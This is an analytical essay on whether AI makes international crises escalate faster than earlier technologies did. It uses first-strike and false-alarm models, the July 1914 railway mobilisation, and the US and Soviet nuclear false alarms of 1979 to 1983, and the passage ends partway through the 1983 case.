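# Whether AI makes crises escalate faster than other technologies do

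## How a crisis escalates and what speed changes

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict that at least one side regards as significant. It can turn a border incident into a war, or a conventional war into a nuclear one. Armed forces are now building artificial intelligence (AI) into weapons, sensors and the software that sorts intelligence, and many writers fear that it could turn a crisis between states into war faster than leaders can understand or stop it. *Accidental Nuclear War* (Wallace, Crissey and Sennott, 1986) described the same fear about missiles with short flight times and automated warning systems, which together might leave too little time in a crisis to tell a false alarm from an attack. Whether AI adds a danger of its own or is another technology that speeds up crises, as earlier ones have, depends on how escalation works and which part of it speed affects.

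### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

The definition above follows *Dangerous Thresholds*, a 2008 study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. A conflict escalates when it crosses a threshold, and thresholds exist in the minds of the people involved, so more violence is not always escalation. The first American firebombing of Tokyo, in March 1945, caused more death and damage than any later air attack on Japan, including the one on Hiroshima, but leaders on both sides saw the atomic bomb as the start of a new phase. American submarines destroyed the Japanese economy over several years without any single action that changed the terms of the war.

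A government escalates deliberately when it knows that an act will probably cross a threshold and goes ahead because it hopes to gain. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to strangle the British war economy. (The gamble failed: Britain held out, and the United States entered the war far sooner than Germany had expected.)

Inadvertent escalation happens when one side's deliberate act affects the other side in a way it did not intend. For example, during NATO's 1995 air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose cruise missiles for an air-defence target because they suited the job. No one had used cruise missiles in that conflict before, and Serbian and Bosnian Serb leaders saw their use as a major escalation.

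Accidental escalation follows from an error, a malfunction or an unauthorised act. On 24 August 1940 a small force of German bombers made a navigational error and hit London by mistake. In response, British aircraft raided Berlin the next night, and that raid contributed to the German decision to begin the Blitz, the bombing campaign against British cities.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Threats may deter a government from escalating deliberately, but they do not prevent it from taking a step it does not know is escalatory. To avoid that, it needs to know what its opponent will not tolerate, which can be hard to establish even afterwards. Historians long assumed that China entered the Korean War in 1950 because United Nations forces were approaching the Yalu River on its border. Chinese records now suggest that the line that mattered was the 38th parallel, much further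 south. Preventing accidents requires training, reliable equipment and firm rules for the forces at the front. But measures that deter a deliberate attack may make accidents more likely.

Responses to false information do not fit neatly into these categories. A government that retaliates for an attack that never happened escalates deliberately, but because of an error, and *Dangerous Thresholds* treats this as a mixed case that resembles accidental escalation in some ways. Johnson (2021) argues in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* that false or manipulated information spread through digital channels can quickly blur the line between intended and unintended use of nuclear weapons.

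A crisis can escalate without ending in war. *Wars Are Not Accidents*, a 2024 essay from the MIT Center for International Studies, points out that truly inadvertent wars are rare and that few conflicts have begun without policymakers' authorisation. This is a reason to doubt the more alarming scenarios, though a leader can authorise a war because they misunderstand the situation.

To compare crises, analysts often use an escalation ladder, a ranked list of steps from protest to all-out nuclear war. The best-known ladder, published by the American strategist Herman Kahn in 1965, has 44 rungs, more than half of which involve some use of nuclear weapons. Lin-Greenberg (2023), in *Evaluating Escalation*, built a newer ladder from a survey of foreign policy experts in several countries and found that actions ranked higher the more physically present and visible they were. A ladder is useful for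 scoring, but *Dangerous Thresholds* objects that "you cannot fall up a ladder", whereas people do stumble into escalation. It instead compares escalation to climbing on a treacherous slope, with the worst outcome at the bottom. It also argues that people escalate, not weapons, but that any technology that lets a force fight with more speed, range and lethality lets it cross thresholds faster.

### The pull of striking first

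Some crises are dangerous even though neither side wants a war. The economist Thomas Schelling explained why in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, a 1958 RAND paper that became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict*. In his example, a householder hears a noise at night, goes downstairs with a gun and finds a burglar who also has one. The burglar would prefer to leave quietly, and the householder would prefer to let him. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or that the householder expects him to shoot, and whoever fires first has the advantage. Between states, the advantage of attacking first over being attacked first is called the first-strike incentive. Crisis stability means that neither side gains by attacking first, even when war seems likely.

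A small calculation shows when a state has an incentive to strike first. Suppose the state loses F if it strikes first, S if it is struck first, and nothing if there is no war. Let p be its estimate of the chance that its opponent will attack. If it waits, its expected loss is p × S. If it strikes, its loss is F. Striking looks better once p × S is greater than F, or equivalently, once p is greater than F/S. Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at RAND, worked out a more general version of this threshold, which he called the "critical risk", in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960).

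With F = 60 and S = 100, the state strikes only if it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 60 percent. Suppose it then acquires missiles accurate enough to destroy most of its opponent's nuclear weapons before they are launched. Attacks on an opponent's weapons, especially its nuclear weapons, are called counterforce. They reduce the harm a state expects to suffer if it strikes first, because the opponent has fewer weapons left to retaliate with. If F falls to 20, the threshold falls to 20 percent. The government is no more aggressive than before and has no new evidence about its opponent, but it will now start a war over a weaker suspicion of attack.

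The opponent can make the same calculation. Suppose two states each have F = 60 and S = 100, and each puts the chance of an attack by the other at 30 percent. Both wait, because their threshold is 60 percent. Then one gets the new missiles, and its threshold drops to 20 percent. Its estimate is still 30 percent, so it now has reason to strike. The other state's costs have not changed, but it can see that its rival has reason to strike, so its own estimate jumps from 30 percent to near certainty, well above its threshold. Both now have grounds to attack, though both would still prefer peace.

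Schelling also asked whether fear can feed on itself, with each side growing more afraid because the other is. He gave two rational players a known chance of attacking irrationally, and set the value of peace at 1, of a successful surprise attack at 0.5, of suffering one at minus 0.5, and of a simultaneous attack at zero. When the chance was 20 percent for each player, neither chose to attack. When it was 80 percent for one and 20 percent for the other, both did. Fear did not build up gradually between these cases. Below a limit, which was 50 percent for these values, it made no difference to either player's choice, and above that limit war was certain.

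To produce a gradual spiral, Schelling had to add either nerves or a warning system that makes mistakes. Such a system can miss a real bomber or mistake a seagull for one, and for a given budget, adjusting it to miss fewer bombers causes more false alarms. A government that becomes more afraid will usually accept that tradeoff. This makes it more likely to attack by mistake, which gives its opponent a reason to make the same adjustment. Depending on the numbers, the process either settles down or keeps escalating. Warning systems can therefore add to the risk of a first strike as well as help defend against one.

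A threshold can also fall because being attacked first becomes more harmful. Ellsberg considered a plan to place unprotected American missiles in Europe. A Soviet surprise attack could destroy them easily, so they would add little to the harm the Soviet Union would suffer if it struck first. They would, however, make an American first strike much worse for the Soviet Union. In the terms used here, F would stay near 60 while S rose to, say, 150, and the Soviet threshold would drop from 60 percent to 40. Ellsberg favoured a second-strike force, meaning nuclear weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate, such as missiles on submarines. If each side has one, F rises towards S, and when the two are equal a state gains nothing by going first, even if it is certain that an attack is coming. In *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) reached the related conclusion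 that the types and posture of forces in the arsenals of the 1980s affected stability more than their numbers, so cuts alone might make matters worse.

All of this is an illustration, not a way of predicting wars. Ellsberg described his framework as at most "a machine for asking useful questions". It treats a government as a single decision-maker with two options, but real governments can also put forces on alert, negotiate or wait another hour, and the people in them disagree about the odds. It assumes that they know F and S. It also counts peace as a loss of zero, which is wrong for a state that is losing ground without a war. If peace means a loss of 20, Ellsberg's general formula puts the threshold at (60 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 50 percent instead of 60, so such a state needs less provocation. The calculation also leaves out time.

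### Decision time and checking time

Schelling explained why time matters in a magazine article, *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (1960). "Accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war," he wrote, and he argued that an accident is most dangerous when it forces a hurried decision. If a state loses nothing by striking an hour later than its enemy, it can spend the hour finding out what happened. He therefore distinguished forces prone to accidents from forces prone to accidental war. Keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock may well lead to more crashes, but those bombers would survive a surprise attack on their bases. Their government then has less need to react at once to an ambiguous signal, and the opponent, knowing this, can be calmer too.

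Decision time, T, is the time between a warning and the last moment when a response is still possible. Checking time is the time needed to find out that a warning or report is false, and c is its average. Suppose the people and machines doing the checking are as likely to find an uncaught error in the next minute as they were in any earlier minute. The chance of catching the error within the decision time is then 1 − exp(−T/c), where exp is the exponential function.

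| Decision time T (minutes) | Average checking time c (minutes) | Chance of catching the error in time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 95% |
| 10 | 10 | 63% |
| 5 | 10 | 39% |
| 5 | 5 | 63% |
| 5 | 2.5 | 86% |

The chance of missing the error depends only on the ratio of decision time to checking time. If decision time falls from 30 minutes to 5 and checking time stays the same, the chance rises from 1 in 20 to 3 in 5. Halving both times leaves it unchanged. The state in the last row has half the decision time of the state in the second row, but it is less likely to miss the error because it checks four times as fast. So knowing that a technology "speeds up war" is not enough to tell whether it makes mistakes more likely. A faster weapon shortens the decision time of the state it threatens, while faster analysis of sensor data shortens the checking time of the state that owns it. AI might do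 either, and it could also lengthen checking time, for instance if analysts cannot see how a system arrived at its warning.

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) modeled false alarms between the United States and Russia in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. In the appendix, they put the average time to resolve an alarm between 1 and 6 minutes, with 3.5 the most likely. They also estimated how much time American leaders would have under launch on warning, the practice of firing nuclear missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. Leaders would have about 20 minutes for long-range missiles from Russian territory, but little more than 3 for missiles from a submarine. With these figures, the formula gives a chance of catching the error above 99 percent for the long-range missiles and near 60 percent for the submarine missiles.

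This model is also only an illustration, and its weakest assumption is a constant rate of discovery. Some errors are obvious within seconds, while others may not be found before the deadline because the evidence against them is missing, because someone forged the report, or because it matches what everyone expected. Standards of proof can also shift. According to an account cited by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attack, gave equal weight to satellites, radar and strategic intelligence during the Cold War. Positive signs from any two of them justified high confidence that an attack was under way. In a severe crisis the intelligence would already point towards war, so a single faulty sensor could have supplied the second sign. Tension can thus make a false alarm more dangerous even if T and c do not change. Podvig (2025), in *False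 alarms and incidents*, also counts false alarms from early-warning systems among the most dangerous nuclear incidents, and considers them more dangerous during a crisis.

The formula also stops at the deadline, but an alarm still unresolved then leads to war only if someone gives the order. Modellers in the 1980s disagreed sharply over this step. Wallace and colleagues estimated that, under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack would occur in about half of lengthy crises. Marsh (1985), a US Navy lieutenant, had already objected in her thesis, *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, to an earlier model by two of the same researchers, in which retaliation followed automatically if an alarm lasted too long. She also objected to Bereanu's model, which joined the American and Soviet warning and launch systems into one automatic circuit, so that a false alarm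 on one side set off the other. In her view, both models left out the people whose job was to check and decide. She concluded that accidental nuclear war was not very probable as long as the United States waited for stronger evidence of attack, but significantly more likely if it adopted launch on warning. The estimates differ so much because the modellers made different assumptions about human judgement, which is the part of the process that automation would alter.

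### What the claim about AI could mean

The claim that AI specifically makes escalation more likely can mean at least three things, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

The claim that AI makes crises escalate faster than other technologies do may mean that AI brings a mechanism no other technology has. The usual candidate is the flash war, a hypothetical conflict in which opposing automated systems escalate against each other before people can intervene. Bereanu's circuit of warning and launch systems shows that the idea of machines provoking each other does not depend on modern AI. Anyone who argues that the mechanism is new therefore has to identify something learning systems do that simpler automatic systems do not.

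A weaker claim is that AI works through familiar mechanisms but has a larger effect than other technologies. Johnson mostly makes this claim. He argues that AI, by leaving less time for decisions, worsens causes of inadvertent escalation that theorists described during the Cold War, such as the confusion of battle and the alarm one state's defensive measures cause in another. He also argues that a technology affects the causes of war through its political and psychological effects, especially on what each side believes about the balance of power. If he is right, a weapon's measured speed is a poor guide to its effect on a crisis, and fear of an AI system could matter even if the system performs badly. But his case rests on theory and scenarios. Showing that AI has a larger effect would require a comparison with crises involving other technologies, covering what set their pace, what rewarded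 acting first, and what slowed or stopped the escalation.

Finally, AI's effect on escalation might be no larger than that of other technologies but harder to remedy. States can count missiles and move submarines away from a coast, but it is less clear how one state could verify what another's software will do. AI may also help with remedies. In a shorter essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, Johnson proposes limits on AI in nuclear command systems, but also suggests that AI could find weaknesses in those systems' cyber defences and reduce the need for inspectors at sensitive sites.

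None of these readings concerns how destructive a war would be. Risk in the usual sense combines probability with consequences, as Hellman notes in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, and a technology can change one without changing the other. A more powerful bomb on a slow aircraft increases the damage but still leaves hours for checking, while software that halves the time for a decision does not make the bomb more destructive.

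In the first-strike calculation, multiplying both costs by ten, from 60 and 100 to 600 and 1,000, makes the war ten times worse but leaves the threshold for starting it at 60 percent. If peace has a cost of 20, the same increase raises the threshold from 50 percent to 59, because the cost of peace is now small relative to the costs of war. New means of destruction can therefore make war more destructive but less likely, whereas a technology that only reduces the time for checking makes mistakes more likely at any level of damage.

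## Railway mobilisation in July 1914

The crisis that started the First World War is still the best-known example of one that moved too fast for the leaders in charge, even though it took place before computers, radar or missiles. Most explanations of its speed start with the railways. The continental powers conscripted young men, discharged them after training and counted on calling up several million of them if war came. During this call-up, known as mobilisation, every discharged man rejoined his unit, and, as The National Archives in Britain describes, guns, ammunition, horses, fodder and field kitchens had to move too. Nearly all of these men and supplies travelled by train.

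### Trains timed to the minute

One of Germany's 40 army corps needed 6,010 railway cars in 140 trains, and as many trains again for its supplies, according to the historian Barbara Tuchman's figures in *The Railways of August 1914* (2014). No staff could plan such traffic during a crisis, so the German General Staff prepared a military timetable in advance and reviewed it every year. *Railroads Mobilization* describes the timetable's standard train, which carried up to 40 men or eight horses per freight car and ran at only about 30 kilometres an hour. Trains running at the same speed can follow one another closely, and in August 1914 one crossed the Hohenzollern Bridge in Cologne every ten minutes. *Railroads During Mobilization* reports that the railways had carried more than two million men forward by the middle of the month.

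The drawback of mobilising by rail was that the plans were hard to change. Each train needed a place on the line, a locomotive and somewhere to unload, and another train needed them soon afterwards, so a change to one train could disrupt many others.

Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time. *Railways (Russian Empire)* (Cvetkovski, 2014) explains that the Russian rail network was too thin for such a large country. The Russian army would take longer to assemble, so Alfred von Schlieffen, chief of the General Staff until 1906, planned to leave the eastern border lightly defended, defeat France first and then turn on Russia. French fortresses blocked the direct route, so the attack would go through neutral Belgium.

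Schlieffen's successor, Helmuth von Moltke, described the later version of the plan in *Betrachtungen und Erinnerungen*, notes he wrote in November 1914. Schlieffen had also wanted to march through the southern Netherlands. Moltke dropped this to avoid making another enemy, but his right wing then had to pass through the narrow gap between Aachen and the Dutch border. This meant seizing the Belgian fortress of Liège almost at once, preferably with its railway intact. A division also had to occupy Luxembourg on the first day of mobilisation, because the deployment needed its railways. The German army therefore could not carry out its timetable without crossing a frontier, whereas other armies could mobilise and then wait behind theirs.

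In *The Schlieffen Plan Debate 1999-2011*, Zuber disputes that the Schlieffen plan was ever the real German war plan. Whether or not he is right, Moltke's notes confirm that Germany planned to march through Belgium and needed to capture Liège.

### Why a few days seemed decisive

Van Evera (1984) collected statements showing that European leaders thought a lead of one to three days in mobilising would be significant. General Joseph Joffre warned the French cabinet that France would lose ten to twelve miles of territory for each day it delayed calling up reservists. The Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, Franz Conrad von Hötzendorf, feared that a Russian offensive would catch his troops while they were still assembling. These men believed that moving second would leave their countries much worse off than moving first.

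This rested on a general belief that attack had the advantage over defence, which Van Evera calls the "cult of the offensive". The belief encouraged both ambition and fear, because it implied that Germany could quickly conquer its neighbours and that they could do the same to Germany. One German general expected to beat France in two weeks. Van Evera argues that the defence was much stronger than such people supposed, so the incentive to move first came largely from a mistake about what armies could do.

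In 1905 Moltke expected a war with France alone to be a "long and tedious struggle", according to research cited by the historian Marc Trachtenberg in *New Light on 1914?* (2017), by Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues. This did not make Moltke more patient, because a commander who thinks he can only just win has even less reason to delay.

Governments also thought they could briefly hide the first steps of mobilisation, which tempted them to start early and deny it. A Russian document of November 1912 recommended "clever diplomatic negotiations" to lull the enemy while preparations went ahead. The secrecy is well documented, but Van Evera admits that direct evidence of motives in 1914 is scarce and that he has to infer them from what leaders believed and did.

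### From the ultimatum to the invasion of Belgium

The crisis began slowly. On 28 June a Bosnian Serb nationalist killed Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. A week later Germany promised Austria-Hungary unconditional support, even if a war with Serbia grew into a European one. Yet Austria-Hungary did not send Serbia an ultimatum until 23 July. According to the historian Annika Mombauer in 1914-1918-online's *July Crisis 1914*, it waited because many soldiers were on harvest leave and because its government wanted the French president out of St Petersburg, where he could have agreed a response with the Tsar in person.

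Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to accept terms it had written so that Serbia would refuse them. Serbia accepted almost all of them, but Austria-Hungary broke off relations anyway. On 24 and 25 July Russian ministers decided to prepare for mobilisation, and the preparations began early on the 26th. That day Moltke drafted a demand that Belgium let German troops through, as the historian Manfried Rauchensteiner records in *The First World War*.

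**28 July.** Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia. Its artillery soon shelled Belgrade, an undefended city, where, Martel writes, two shells exploded in a school.

On 29 July, Tsar Nicholas II signed two decrees, one for partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary alone and one for general mobilisation against Germany as well, according to Mental Floss' *The Opening Shots of The Great War*. That evening, after a telegram from Kaiser Wilhelm II of Germany, he let only the partial mobilisation go ahead. The same day in Berlin, Moltke sent the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, a memorandum, *The Army Intervenes in the Crisis*. In it, he predicted that Austria-Hungary would have to mobilise fully against Russia, Germany would have to support its ally, Russia would call up the rest of its army, and France would join Russia. He warned of "the mutual destruction of the civilized states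 of Europe" and added that Germany's military position was getting worse by the day.

The German chancellor, Bethmann, had assumed that Russia was bluffing until news of its partial mobilisation changed his mind. At 3 a.m. on 30 July he demanded that Vienna accept a negotiated solution. The same day Moltke, the German chief of staff, gave Vienna the opposite advice, urging it to mobilise and warning that "every hour of delay makes the situation worse". That afternoon the Tsar ordered general mobilisation.

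On 31 July, Germany proclaimed an imminent danger of war. It gave Russia 12 hours to stop mobilising and demanded to know whether France would stay neutral in a war between Germany and Russia.

On 1 August, Germany declared war on Russia, and at 5 p.m. the Kaiser ordered mobilisation. France also ordered mobilisation that day. Moltke had already left the palace when the Kaiser called him back to see a telegram from the German ambassador in London, reporting that the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, would guarantee French neutrality if Germany did not attack France. The Kaiser was delighted and told Moltke that the whole army could simply deploy in the east.

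Moltke refused to send the army east instead of west. He said that deploying an army of millions took a year's work and could not be improvised. If the Kaiser insisted, he would have a disorderly crowd of armed men without food. The Kaiser replied that Moltke's uncle, the field marshal who had beaten France in 1870, would have given him a different answer. As a compromise, they agreed that the army would complete its deployment as planned and could then send troops east.

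Moltke may have overstated the difficulty of sending the armies east. HistoryNet notes that he did not tell the Kaiser the staff had also drawn up a plan for an attack there. According to Tuchman, General von Staab, the head of the railway section, later wrote a book arguing that, with notice on 1 August, he could have had four of the seven armies in the east by 15 August. Nobody could test that claim, but the General Staff had stopped preparing an eastern deployment in April 1913, so Germany lacked an alternative partly because of its officers' decision the year before and partly because of the nature of railways.

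Moltke then lost an argument over occupying Luxembourg. Bethmann objected that it would threaten France, and the Kaiser had an aide order the division at Trier not to march. Moltke went home in tears and refused to sign the written confirmation. At about 11 p.m. the Kaiser summoned him again and showed him a telegram from King George V, who knew of no British guarantee and thought the ambassador must have misunderstood. "Now you can do what you want," the Kaiser said. Moltke believed that the Kaiser would not have signed the mobilisation order if the first telegram had arrived half an hour earlier. Moltke's account warrants some caution, because he wrote it from memory, when he was ill and recently dismissed, and meant it only for his wife.

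On 2 August, German troops entered Luxembourg and Germany presented its demand to Belgium. Germany declared war on France on the 3rd and invaded Belgium on the 4th. Britain declared war on Germany the same day.

### War by timetable

The British historian A. J. P. Taylor concluded that the war was "imposed on the statesmen of Europe by railway timetables", a line Derrick quotes in *Railways and the mobilisation for war in 1914*. Every power relied on trains to mobilise, and in *War by Timetable* (1969) Taylor argued that the plans, above all Germany's, contained a flaw that made war unavoidable once someone set them in motion. Each government had expected its ability to mobilise to frighten the others into backing down. Taylor wrote that "the deterrent failed to deter" and suggested that his own time could learn from this.

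On this reading, 1914 was an almost purely inadvertent escalation. Governments mobilised deliberately, but their plans turned a threat into a war they had not meant to start. The technology, or at least the way military staffs had organised it, was the main cause, and more flexible plans might have prevented the war. Ham, however, argues in *War by train timetable* that the trains could technically have been stopped, but that this was difficult because each side's departures would set off the other's.

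Herwig objects in *The Marne, 1914* that no government referred to an inexorable timetable when it decided on war, and that civilian leaders weighed their options. Trachtenberg argues that these leaders also understood what mobilisation meant. The Russians knew that their early measures might provoke Germany, so they tried to hide them. Bethmann had Moltke's forecast in writing before Russia ordered general mobilisation.

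Trachtenberg accepts that this order cut short talks that might have produced a settlement, but he points out that the talks had become serious only because armies were moving. Bethmann had shown little interest in compromise until the partial mobilisation convinced him that Russia was not bluffing. The measures that made war likely therefore also made governments want to negotiate. If this is right, railways made each step riskier, and leaders escalated deliberately, using that risk to pressure their opponents, but misjudged how far the others would go.

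Other historians think that who mobilised first is the wrong question. In the same forum, Dale Copeland argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a limited punishment of Serbia because it expected Russia to become too strong to fight. Mombauer, more cautiously, writes that most decision-makers in Vienna and Berlin did not want a European war but were willing to risk one, and that Vienna had ruled out a diplomatic success as worthless. Bethmann later admitted that the war had been "in a certain sense" preventive, and that the generals had told him Germany could still fight without being defeated, but not in two years' time.

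Trachtenberg replies that some French and Russian leaders thought similarly. The deputy chief of the French army, for example, wrote on 30 July that there would never be a better occasion. Copeland answers that France and Russia mobilised because they expected a German attack within days, whereas Germany was trying to prevent a decline that was still years away.

If German intentions were decisive, slower trains in July might have changed only the date of the war. Technology would still have mattered over a period of years, since German leaders feared Russia's planned railways as well as its larger army. Mitchell (1992) similarly argues in *The Great Train Race* that railways sped up the competition between France and Germany, even if they did not lead directly to war.

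Taylor's thesis that railway timetables drove the powers into war explains the days after 30 July better than the weeks before. Timetables did not cause Austria-Hungary to attack Serbia or Germany to promise its support. Even on 1 August, the Kaiser could halt a division with a single order. The division later advanced because Britain turned out not to have made the offer of neutrality that had prompted the order.

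### Why nobody stopped it

Governments set the pace of the crisis until late July, when it began to depend on mobilisation plans built around the railways. Under those plans, leaders had days to act, far longer than the minutes that missiles would later allow. A lack of time to check warnings was not the main problem, because the most important warnings, that Russia was mobilising, were true. A false report from London made peace seem more likely, but a telegram corrected it within hours.

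Leaders lacked time to negotiate once they had begun to take the danger seriously. Trachtenberg finds it astonishing how little thought any government had given to the terms of a settlement. On 31 July Grey was ready to tell France and Russia that Britain would stand aside if they rejected a reasonable German proposal, but by then the German government was learning of Russia's general mobilisation.

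The advantage of moving first was also shrinking. Germany's plan worked only if Russia was slow, so every Russian preparation cut into the time Germany hoped to have to defeat France. Waiting might have been safe if Germany could have trusted Russia to stop, but on 29 July the Russian foreign minister falsely assured the German ambassador that Russia was taking no steps against Germany. France kept its troops ten kilometres behind the border to avoid an accidental clash, but this did not slow the mobilisations.

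Armies had mobilised before without going to war. Austria-Hungary did so in 1912 and then stood down. According to *The First World War*, the episode left the army so bitter that its chief of staff said in 1914 he could order another mobilisation only if war was certain.

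## Nuclear missiles and the false alarms of 1979 to 1995

Nuclear warheads on long-range missiles cut decision time more sharply than any other technology before AI, from the days leaders had in July 1914 to minutes. A missile from a Soviet silo would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, according to *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), the report of an inquiry by two US senators. A missile from a submarine near the coast would have taken much less. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents, puts the warning time for a submarine launch in the late 1960s at three to seven minutes.

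### From launch to a leader's decision

The American warning system relies on two kinds of sensor. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine soon after launch, and ground radars detect the missile itself some minutes later. Because they work on different physical principles, something that causes a false reading in one is unlikely to cause one in the other.

In 1980 all the sensor data went to NORAD, which sent its analysis to command posts at the Pentagon, at a backup site in Maryland, and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles. These three posts also received some of the data directly. If anything looked like a threat, duty officers at the four posts held a missile display conference by telephone. The next step was a threat assessment conference, which brought in senior commanders and started precautions such as getting airborne command posts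 ready to take off. Only a missile attack conference would include the president, and nobody had ever called one.

Missile display conferences, the lowest step, were routine. In 1979 the posts held 1,544 about harmless events and 78 about possible threats to North America. They held only four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980.

*Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch* (Podvig, 2006) compared how much time the two countries would have, given where their forces and radars were at the time.

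| | Attack on the United States | Attack on Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time of a submarine-launched missile | about 25 minutes | 15 minutes or less |
| First detection | soon after launch | in some cases only 20 minutes before impact |
| Confirmation by both satellite and radar | usually 20 to 25 minutes before impact | 15 to 17 minutes before impact, or as little as 10 |

The United States had more time because Russian submarines stayed far from its coast and its radars could detect missiles early in their flight.

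A leader gets only part of this time to decide, because officers must first assess the warning and crews must then receive the order. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. Barrett and colleagues give a much longer estimate of about 20 minutes for missiles from Russian territory.

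### Launch on warning and vulnerable silos

A silo cannot move, and the enemy knows where it is. If the enemy's warheads are accurate enough to destroy it, its missile is useful only if launched before the warheads land. The owner can strike first, accept the loss and rely on other weapons, or launch on warning. In the first-strike calculation, launch on warning keeps F high because an attacker would probably hit empty silos. Podvig notes that it also reduces the pressure to strike first, since even vulnerable missiles can escape an attack.

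The drawback is that leaders must act on the warning alone. A false warning sets off the same procedures as a real attack, so it is harder to recognise than, for instance, an attempted unauthorised launch. Reducing the number of missiles does not necessarily help. In Podvig's model of a cut to 500 warheads on alert on each side, fewer Russian missiles survived an American first strike than with the forces of 2005, because he assumed that Russia would still keep many warheads together in silos.

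Podvig (2003), in *Russian Early-Warning System and Danger of Inadvertent Launch*, argues that the Soviet Union did not plan to launch on warning. Its heavy investment in the 1970s in silo-based missiles with several warheads each had led nearly all Western observers to conclude that it did. Soviet radars left gaps to the north and north-west, and the satellites could not detect launches from submarines. The Soviet military expected a "period of tensions" before any nuclear war, with hours or days to disperse and prepare its forces.

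Soviet procedure also delayed a launch. Podvig (2025) reports in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* that the peacetime system could not physically carry out a launch order until the leadership sent a preliminary command. The General Staff would then normally wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before anyone ordered retaliation. Under the assumptions in one Soviet document, only about 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack, but they could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Most of this evidence comes from memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed nuclear use in response to reliable data on a missile launch, though Podvig doubts that this is the preferred option.

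### Training data at NORAD, November 1979

On 9 November 1979, warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles approaching North America. Technicians had been testing NORAD's computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow reached the live display. Press reports mistakenly said that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. Hartinger (1980), NORAD's commander, told the Air Force that months of tests had failed to reproduce the fault and that the cause might have been human error, computer error or both. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but was refused for lack of funds.

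Ten fighters and the president's emergency command aircraft took off, though the president was not aboard. Missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their planes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015). After about six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed the attack. NORAD staff also contacted the radar sites, which had detected nothing. NORAD officers later said they had thought almost from the start that it was very likely a false alarm, and relations with Moscow were calm enough to support their doubts.

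The Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev learned of the alarm, probably from the American press, and wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The United States replied almost three weeks later, calling his message "inaccurate and unacceptable".

### A faulty chip, June 1980

At about 2.25 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a SAC display showed two missiles launched from submarines, and 18 seconds later 200. Within about two minutes, SAC's duty controller had sent bomber and tanker crews to start their engines. NORAD gave the all-clear about a minute later. But displays kept showing false numbers. SAC's showed 2,020 land-based missiles, the Pentagon's then showed 200 submarine missiles, and a later reading showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed.

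A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarm. NORAD constantly sent the other posts test messages to check its communication lines. These had the same format as an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles, and the chip turned some of the zeros into 2s at random. NORAD's own screens received the data by another route, so they never showed the false numbers, and NORAD had no way to see what it was sending.

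The duty officers caught the error because the displays fed directly by the satellites and radars showed no missiles. Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter in the memorandum *False Missile Alert* (U.S. Department of Defense, 1980) that the officers had therefore suspected a false alarm from the beginning. The reported missile counts also fit no plausible pattern of attack and differed from one post to another.

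Although checking had taken only about three minutes, the response went on for another half-hour, and the incident lasted 33 minutes in all. At 2.49, long after NORAD's all-clear, the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference, which led an airborne command post in the Pacific to take off. Hart and Goldwater said the conference was meant to end the incident and make sure that everyone knew there was no threat. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a minute-by-minute reconstruction, Podvig finds this explanation too generous. He sees no good reason why the officers did not stop earlier, and concludes that checklists easily override judgement.

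The error returned on 6 June, while NORAD was running the same equipment to find the fault. SAC crews started their aircraft engines again. NORAD formally rejected the warning within four minutes, but SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert. Afterwards NORAD changed the format of the test message, and SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's numbers with direct sensor data before sending crews to their aircraft.

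The best-known story from these incidents comes from a memoir by Robert Gates, a colleague of Brzezinski. According to Gates, an aide woke Brzezinski at 3 a.m. to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. He was a minute away from calling Carter when the aide called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing. Gates blamed exercise tapes for the false alarm. The National Security Archive dated the call to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) places it on 3 June 1980, which fits the 3 a.m. call better.

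### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's new satellite warning system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) identifies sunlight reflected off high clouds as the probable cause. The satellite watched American missile fields at a shallow angle, which its designers had chosen to reduce interference from natural light. Near the autumn equinox, the Sun, the satellite and a missile base in Montana lined up so that the clouds could reflect sunlight into the sensor. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting.

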